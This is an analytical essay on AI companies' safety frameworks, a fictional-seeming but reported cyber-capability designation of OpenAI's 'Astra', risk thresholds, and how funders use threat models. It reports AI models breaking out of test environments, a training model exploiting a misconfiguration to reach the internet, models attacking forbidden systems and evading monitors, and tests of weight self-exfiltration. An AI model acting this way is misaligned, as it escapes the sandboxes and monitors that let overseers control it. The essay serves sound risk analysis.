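The level above High, "Critical", is for abilities that would create a new kind of threat rather than increase an existing one. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can either find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's rule in 2025 was to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

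The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The company may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. If it does, it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This clause is reasonable up to a point, because a criminal whom OpenAI turns away could use the rival's model, but it also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards.

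### Which dangers make the list

OpenAI closely tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for the harm to occur, and the relevant AI ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these conditions in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

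OpenAI dropped persuasion, a category in its earlier framework, saying that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list for areas it is still researching. It said that the physical obstacles are large and that nobody can study the subject fully without access to classified information, but it didn't argue that a nuclear attack would be less severe.

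So the list partly reflects what a company can test. That is reasonable for a company deciding which tests to run, but a funder would be wrong to read the list as a ranking of dangers. For example, the slow replacement of officials by AI systems would probably fail the second condition no matter how much harm it did.

The research list also includes models that copy themselves, act alone for long periods or undermine their own safeguards, because OpenAI considered those threat models immature. But in its cyber category, OpenAI warned that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Fifteen months later, its agents broke out of their test environment. The threat model had anticipated this, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover those tests.

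In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, it also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it explains how a model's abilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together and how much risk it thinks remains.

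OpenAI's public document contains only a few sentences on each pathway. OpenAI discusses threat models with its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders can check SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios for missing steps, but they can't do the same for OpenAI's full threat models. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to make a biological weapon would help people who want to make one. That justification is less convincing for pathways in which the model itself causes the harm.

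### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was testing, was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and two days later the company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra.

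The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had already retired its automated tests for the High level because they had become too easy. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of the answers. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and used that to take control. OpenAI then assembled 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

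OpenAI's experts also gave Astra real targets and supervised it for safety, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on its hardest set of challenges, which involve real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

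OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems, and a browser and an operating system do not obviously meet it. The company allows itself to use overall judgement as well as test scores, and if it misjudged this case, it was probably too cautious. Another company could use the same freedom to delay an inconvenient designation.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but smaller-scale work continued. It then announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient, so no model was ever officially Critical and officially without safeguards at the same time. OpenAI can reply that it acted as soon as it couldn't rule out the danger, without waiting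 for the designation. That is to its credit, but a rule that depends on a designation still lets the company choose when the rule begins to apply.

The company had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. A critic had pointed out a related gap in the 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the critic thought the framework wasn't much of a commitment.

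### What the designation changed

The main effect for most customers was that they could not use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI reserved these for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the new safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

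The designation's effects inside OpenAI are hard to separate from those of the July break-in, because the company was responding to both in the same few weeks. One change clearly came from the assessment of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company monitors reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and after 7 August it extended this monitoring to everything Astra does with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. If it raises the most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

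OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting help at least once, so OpenAI also needs its other safeguards, such as software that screens conversations. In a test modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

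OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and when OpenAI's researchers told it to evade their monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The company has extended its monitoring just as its models are becoming better at avoiding it. OpenAI says it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

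### Changes after the summer

The threat model behind the early frameworks mostly concerned what customers might do with a released model. Since July 2026, OpenAI has paid much more attention to what a model might do on the company's own computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

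Some of this was a response to an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

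Rules also need people to apply them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the same staff for this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Does a threshold measure risk?

Touzet and colleagues object that developers' published risk estimates mostly stop at capability scores, which are only an input to a risk model. Suppose two companies have models with identical hacking scores, both over the same threshold. One company gives its model to 100 vetted security engineers, and the other lets anyone download it. The second model poses a much greater risk to a hospital.

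OpenAI's framework partly meets this objection. Before a release, staff must list the ways severe harm could happen and assess the risk that remains after the safeguards. However, the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a number, so an outsider who disagreed about Astra would have no definite claim to dispute.

The main argument for thresholds is that developers can already test for them, while estimates of risk are still poor. SaferAI's ransomware simulation produced estimates that varied roughly two-hundredfold, so a regulator who set a limit near the middle of that range couldn't tell whether a developer had exceeded it. A hacking test at least produces a result within days, and a developer can repeat it on the next model.

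I think this defence is right about the tests but overstates the case for the thresholds, because deciding which score counts as dangerous is itself a rough estimate of risk. In one of OpenAI's virology tests, the warning level is 31%, because about a fifth of the experts who took the test scored at least that. Astra scored 56%. But the High threshold concerns helping a beginner to make a weapon, and nobody has shown that models become able to do this at 31%. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with access to strong models were no more likely to finish the core tasks. For three newer biology tests, OpenAI says that setting a level is difficult and that it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

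Around the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measurement even further removed from the harm. It suggested that developers agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing a limit, and the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. An advantage of perplexity is that it can be measured without anyone having imagined the right pathway to harm. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. They also don't show whether a model is good at chemistry or at poetry.

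Thresholds seem most useful as warnings. When one is crossed, the developer still has to work out how much harm is likely and which safeguard would reduce it most, which requires at least a rough risk model. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance.

### One failure in a billion hours

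Aviation regulators do set such a limit. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show this by flying. With no failures at all, it would take about 3 billion hours to be 95% confident, or some 340,000 years for a single plane. Engineers calculate it from the parts instead. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, and the plane is lost only if both fail in the same hour, the chance is:

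1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion per hour

An AI developer would have trouble with every part of this argument. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Even zero flags would only have ruled out a rate above about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

Calculating the risk from a system's parts is no easier. A developer could treat the model as one system and the monitor as its backup, but the two aren't independent if both learned from similar data and have the same blind spots, or if the model can learn to evade the monitor, which an engine can't do. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with firm guarantees, and they want research into AI systems with parts that engineers can prove safe. Cutting a model off from the internet is perhaps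 the nearest thing developers have today, because it relies on people configuring the network correctly, not on the model behaving well.

A safety limit also has to account for the number of copies. A million copies of a model running day and night would accumulate 8.76 billion hours in a year. If each met the aviation standard exactly, there would be about nine catastrophes a year. Reducing that to one a century would require a limit of about one catastrophe per trillion hours for each copy. A regulator would do better to set a limit for all the copies together, and to make it stricter for harms larger than a plane crash.

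In late September 2026, OpenAI recommended safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

### What the European code requires

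The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 asks for both a threshold and a risk model. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories must write scenarios of how it could come about. They must then use these scenarios to model the risk with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, though not necessarily as a number. They must also define in advance the levels of risk at which they would act, at least in terms of what the model can do.

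The code has already affected what companies write down. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit the code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The document has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the company's main framework. OpenAI had taken persuasion out of its own list thirteen months earlier, and it presumably added the related risk of harmful manipulation because regulators had asked for it. The company says the older framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, so it isn't clear how much work the new sections have led to.

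There is very little enforcement to judge, because the European Commission could only begin to enforce these parts of the AI Act in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Signatories send their reports to the Commission and don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether officials are accepting weak ones. The most informative early case would be the Commission sending back a list of test scores that a developer had submitted as its risk model.

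### The companies' own exercises

Developers also use scenarios to prepare for crises. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relies on reporting by Axios. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said that the company doesn't treat them as inevitable.

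The planning reportedly includes how to educate Congress after a major incident. The planners expect that Congress would try to slow or shut down AI development and that the attempt would run into serious difficulties. They may be right, but they work for companies that would lose a great deal from a shutdown, and unlike RAND they haven't published an account of who played, what was in the script or what went wrong. Officials would have good reason to want to take part. In RAND Europe's exercise, the ministers had to rely on a fictional company's account of how dangerous its model was. A joint exercise would let real officials find out beforehand what a real company could tell them in the first few hours of an incident.

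## What funders and research institutes do with the results

A funder that publishes a threat model and then announces grants to reduce the danger it describes might have made the same grants anyway. Suppose a charity publishes a threat model in March that identifies exposed backups as hospitals' weak point, and in June it pays for offline backups at ten hospitals. The threat model may have led to the grants, but the charity might have been responding to a gang that shut down the local hospital in May, or a backup company might have been the only applicant.

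Three tests help to tell influence from justification after the fact:

- The funder's own documents name the pathway.
- The money or the research agenda changed after the analysis, not before it.
- No simpler cause, such as public alarm or the supply of applicants, explains the change.

Ruling out simpler causes is the hardest, because several causes usually act at once and funders rarely record what they would otherwise have done.

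### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued early that year, offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research in 21 areas, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

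The call describes two scenarios that "shape our choice of research areas". In one, companies and governments give important work to AI agents about as capable as people, and some agents have developed goals that conflict with their users' goals. In the other, AI automates AI research and far exceeds human ability, and safety methods that relied on people catching its mistakes stop working. The eight areas marked as favourites fit these scenarios. They include tests of whether AI systems could collude against their overseers, and experiments on AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

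The staff also said that their list leaned towards subjects their own grant evaluators knew, and that it wasn't meant to show which areas were objectively most important. They called the exercise partly an experiment to find out how many people wanted such funding. They set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks themselves, which is the work that produces threat models. But a separate call on AI governance, described in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, did invite "strategic analysis and threat modeling".

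Joe Carlsmith's estimate can't be the original reason Coefficient made AI a priority, because Coefficient has made AI grants since 2015, six years before Carlsmith, then on its staff, put numbers on his six premises. The estimate may have affected the amounts. A staff member wrote in *New roles on my team* that annual giving to technical safety was considerably higher in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before. But the increase could also be due to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 or to a change in who made the decisions, since three of the people who had run the programme left in 2021.

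In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), a Coefficient grantmaker gives a clearer example of a forecast changing a funder's behaviour. The grantmaker says that as the team came to expect advanced AI sooner, it put more effort into recruiting founders for new organisations and less into waiting for applications, and it closed a call for proposals to free up staff. Another reason given for the change is that the team hadn't received good applications for many important projects, such as technology for verifying international agreements.

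Staff time also limits what Coefficient funds. The grantmaker expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026 and thought a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. One commenter doubted that staff were the obstacle and named five organisations that could absorb another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that such groups might want money from other sources, fall below Coefficient's bar, or be waiting for someone to investigate them. A lack of grants to a field therefore doesn't show that Coefficient thinks it unimportant.

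A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* said that most of the areas seemed to be evaluation or basic science, while some of the more directly useful alignment work needs near-frontier models and a lot of computing power. That work suits AI companies better than universities. If the commenter is right, the list partly reflects what people outside the companies can do.

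Threat models can also have more influence than the documents show. MATS, a training programme, describes a placement with the team in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The tasks include writing up a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability, reviewing literature, and collecting outside experts' opinions. An expert whose views were shaped by a threat model can pass on its conclusions without mentioning it.

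Coefficient Giving is interested in forecasts but no longer plans to fund forecasting as a separate cause. In February 2026, it announced in a notice on its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to fund fewer proposals than planned.

### The AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) documents a closer link between threat analysis and research. Its *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025 according to the trade association techUK (2025), covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks made worse by the most advanced AI in particular. It also favours solutions that a government-backed body is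 best placed to deliver, a criterion based on AISI's own strengths rather than the size of the danger.

AISI's researchers use fault trees and STPA to map how people could lose control of autonomous systems. They compare the results with the safeguards that developers have or plan, ask which future abilities would defeat those safeguards, and build tests for those abilities. One resulting benchmark has 50 tasks related to self-replication. Outsiders can't check every step because AISI doesn't publish some sensitive methods and objectives.

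Politics explains the general direction of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at least as well as threat analysis does. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and strengthened its focus on security. Threat analysis seems to influence which tests AISI's researchers build more than which dangers they study.

AISI also funds alignment research, and on 30 July 2025 it launched a fund of over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*). The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The 60 winners are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).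 An equal split of the money would give each about £450,000.

The fund's documents describe a danger but hardly any of the pathways that could lead to it. *Our priority research areas*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out two problems, which are how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It then groups the research by academic discipline, so that economists or mathematicians can find questions that suit them. It covers some subjects in more detail largely because AISI's staff or collaborators have already worked on them.

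The selection process didn't require a pathway either. Staff cut the applications to 101 by judging relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. The harm a project might prevent isn't a separate criterion, though "relevance" may cover some of it. One grant supports Stanford researchers developing a training method with more predictable results. This could help under many threat models, so nobody could tell from the grant which one persuaded AISI.

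The fund started less than three months after the agenda, which is consistent with the analysis having influenced the funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the launch also came a week after the White House called for similar funding. A week is too short to assemble an international coalition, so the White House's call probably affected the publicity more than the decision. The fund later grew after new donors joined, not after a new estimate of the risk.

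Budgets also stop growing for reasons that have little to do with risk. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for another round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. In a later notice on the project, AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it hadn't announced that alignment had become less urgent.

The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a smaller programme that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, comes closer to testing for simpler causes because it asks applicants for research that wouldn't happen without the grant. Few funders apply the same test to their own decisions by asking whether they would have made them without the threat model.

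### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round (SFF, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025) and between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

Tallinn's published priorities are mostly remedies rather than threats. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of who pays for what, lists speed limits on AI, off-switches, liability laws and the certification of data centres among them. A reader can guess that the off-switches are meant for AI that people might lose control of. But certifying data centres could help against a rogue AI agent, a secret military project or a careless company, and each would call for a different inspection.

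Twelve evaluators, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls recommenders, took part in its 2025 round and brought their own threat models. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of them, including Nate Soares, who had assigned a probability of more than 77% to Carlsmith's chain of premises. Finding out whether this estimate affected any funding would require comparing Soares's evaluations with those of a recommender who thinks the risk is low, and knowing how far Tallinn deferred to each. Tallinn's own views are a simpler explanation for the overall pattern, because he sets the priorities and decides whom to trust.

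Some funders say that an event prompted their grants. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, directed over $1 million to frontier AI risks in the first half of 2026. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) says these risks are "no longer hypothetical" and cites Claude Mythos's ability to break into computer networks. Threat models may have prepared the charity's staff to see a hacking tool as a warning of something worse, even if the grants look like a response to an event rather than to threat models. That influence would be very hard to measure from a list of grants.

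### Priorities by agreement

Researchers can also draw up a list of research priorities together instead of starting from one funder's reasoning. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft written by a committee of eight. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments back, and on earlier lists from AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. After several rounds of comments, the organisers published the points that had broad support.

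Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** finding out how likely and how severe a harm is.
- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it does so.
- **Control:** monitoring systems after release, intervening when necessary, and making society more resilient.

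Risk assessment includes forecasting and studies of AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy. Loss-of-control assessment is listed last of its seven topics, separately from tests for dangerous capabilities, though the order isn't a ranking. Song and colleagues call quantitative risk assessment an important open area of research. The participants therefore recommended developing methods that could rank dangers by risk, but they chose their own priorities by discussion.

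The result is useful to a funder who wants to know whether a topic has serious support. It doesn't show which topic should get the next $10 million, because it has no costs or ranking and leaves out policy research. Song and colleagues draw attention to safety research that rivals would gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. But seeking broad agreement also tends to exclude ideas that a few people consider vital and many dislike. Someone who thinks developers should stop building larger models would have trouble getting that view into such a document, even if it covered policy.

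The Consensus and AISI's agenda came out two days apart, AISI staff attended the conference, and the committee had used one of AISI's earlier lists. The similarity between the two documents is therefore not evidence that one influenced the other.

### Following one pathway: stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights, but a model might also copy its own weights out, which researchers call self-exfiltration. A strict limit on how much data can leave the building would slow down both, while background checks on employees would help only against the spies.

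AISI has documented the early steps, from threat model to tests. Its control researchers, who study how to contain AI systems that may be misaligned, treat the removal of model weights as one of four core threat models. The others are leaking secrets, running unauthorised copies inside a company, and sabotaging safety research. In one AISI test, an AI system has to copy out weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI noticing. AISI also planned to test whether AI could attack a developer's computers well enough to take the weights, or slip flaws into the developer's code that would leave the weights exposed.

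At Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own funds, programme officer Ajay Karpur leads grantmaking on the theft, sabotage and self-exfiltration of advanced AI systems. Coefficient's 2025 technical call did not include protecting model weights as an area, but a 2026 post by one of its grantmakers lists information security among the subjects for which new staff might develop a strategy.

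The public can't trace how these priorities affect funding. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, but Longview offers the report on those grants to people who may donate over $100,000, so ordinary readers can't use it to find out how much went to protecting weights or why that work seemed better than the alternatives. Longview is also closing a fund that was open to small donors. More than 2,000 people had contributed to it, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, and Longview plans to publish a final report on its grants. Longview has good reasons for some secrecy, since a list of funded security projects could show a thief where the weaknesses are, but it could publish a total without that risk.

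The interest in protecting model weights also has simpler explanations. Coefficient's grantmaker opens the 2026 post with Mythos Preview's ability to find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, which would make any funder think about computer security. Developers want to protect a valuable product and, as with sandboxes, may soon pay for better security themselves. Song and colleagues mention model theft in discussing how outside auditors could examine a system without endangering the developer's intellectual property.

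Respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues rated protecting model weights as important but hard to advance with $10 million over two years. A funder who disagrees could fairly easily make its decisions traceable by publishing, for each grant, the sum, the attack step it should make harder and the result that would count as success. Success might mean that hired testers who needed three weeks to steal a dummy file before the grant fail to steal it in three months afterwards.

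### Who pays for the exercises

RAND acknowledges support for its synthesis of 26 games from gifts made or recommended by Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge, among others. These donors also fund work to prepare for advanced AI, and players in RAND's exercises generally recommend such preparation. Critics can reasonably worry about a loop in which a funder concerned about AGI pays for an exercise, the script assumes an AGI crisis, the players find the government unprepared, and the funder cites their finding as a reason to spend more on preparation.

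RAND states that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", that it initiated the work independently, and that its reports go through rigorous peer review. The loop can still exist if all of this is true, because donors can affect which findings get published by choosing whom to fund. Suppose ten research groups want to study AGI crises. Five would conclude that governments need major new preparations, and five that ordinary emergency plans are enough. If donors fund four from the first five and one from the second, 80% of the published reports will call for major preparations, although the researchers were evenly split. Peer reviewers can find faulty reasoning in these reports, but they can't correct the imbalance because the other studies were never funded.

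RAND could test its independence convincingly by running the same scenario for a sponsor who would prefer the opposite answer, such as a finance ministry looking for savings. Nearly any session will produce a list of missing plans, so RAND could also give players a fixed budget and a list of existing programmes, make them cut something to pay for each new measure, and see whether any group decides that current plans are good enough. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions "hundreds" of simulations, so an account of every session, with the scripts, would show whether the published ones are typical. Donors could disclose whether they renewed grants to groups that found little need for preparation.

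Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, an entry on a site that collects grant data, lists $1,535,000 plus $500,000 in matching funds from SFF's 2025 round for the organisation behind *AI 2027*. If that is right, Tallinn supports people whose forecasts strengthen the case for his own priorities. The grant doesn't show whether the forecasts persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies support its Alignment Project, with OpenAI providing about a fifth of the money. An AI company would probably prefer reassuring results about its own models, whereas a funder of RAND's exercises might welcome alarming ones.

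This research needs funding, and people who think a danger is imaginary seldom provide it. A finding can still be correct whoever paid for it. For example, the European ministers who had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis could confirm that by asking their own departments. The source of funding matters most for conclusions that nobody can check outside the exercise, such as how much more a government should spend.

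### Herding and rival threat models

If one organisation provides most of the money, its threat models can become everyone's. These are the bulletin's figures for the six largest funders by expected spending in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
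| SFF | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only its public grants. On these numbers, Coefficient provided about three quarters of the total in 2025 and will provide a little under three fifths in 2026. The newer money may not be independent of Coefficient, which also advises dozens of other AI safety funders.

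The lists of priorities also overlap. AISI refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the Singapore committee drew on AISI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of SFF's nine named recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also contributed to the Singapore Consensus. This is normal in a small field, and people may agree because the arguments are good. But suppose five funders each have a 30% chance of overlooking an important pathway. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.2% (0.3⁵) if they search independently, but 30% if they all rely on the same review.

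Sensible funders can also crowd together without copying anyone. Suppose there are two incompatible threat models, with a 60% chance that A is right and a 40% chance that B is. Work based on the wrong one achieves nothing, and quadrupling the money for the right one doubles the benefit. If *x* is the spending in millions of dollars and *p* is the chance that the threat model is right, the expected benefit is:

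*p* × √*x*

If funders put all $100 million into A, the likelier model, the expected benefit is 0.6 × √100 = 6. Putting $69 million into A and $31 million into B raises it to about 7.2, a gain of 20%. A funder with the last $1 million has an even stronger reason to look at what the others are doing. If the other $99 million has gone to A, the last million adds about thirteen times as much expected benefit in B as in A, even though B is less likely to be right.

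Large funders already support work based on different assumptions about alignment to some extent. AISI asks how to stop dangerous actions that an AI system attempts, in case alignment fails, and also how to design systems that don't attempt them, on the assumption that alignment may succeed. A single funder can sensibly pay for both because neither makes the other less useful.

Some threat models imply opposite actions, as the players' beliefs did in Two Moonshots. If one donor pays for advocacy to speed up American AI development and another pays for equally effective advocacy to slow it down, the two campaigns may cancel out. A funder who is unsure which donor is right would do better to pay for research that could settle the question, or for protection that helps in either case, such as securing model weights against theft.

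Supporting unpopular threat models also requires a way to make decisions without agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains that its recommenders discuss and revise their evaluations, but the funder decides separately how much to defer to each one. An idea that eleven of the twelve recommenders reject can therefore still get money if the funder trusts the twelfth. The 2026 round also has separate tracks for freedom and fairness, alongside a main track of $10 million to $20 million, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

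A funder might keep paying for bad ideas just because they are unusual. An unpopular threat model deserves a trial grant if its supporters can explain what the popular ones leave out and say what evidence would change their minds. If they can't, most other researchers may have had a good reason to reject it.
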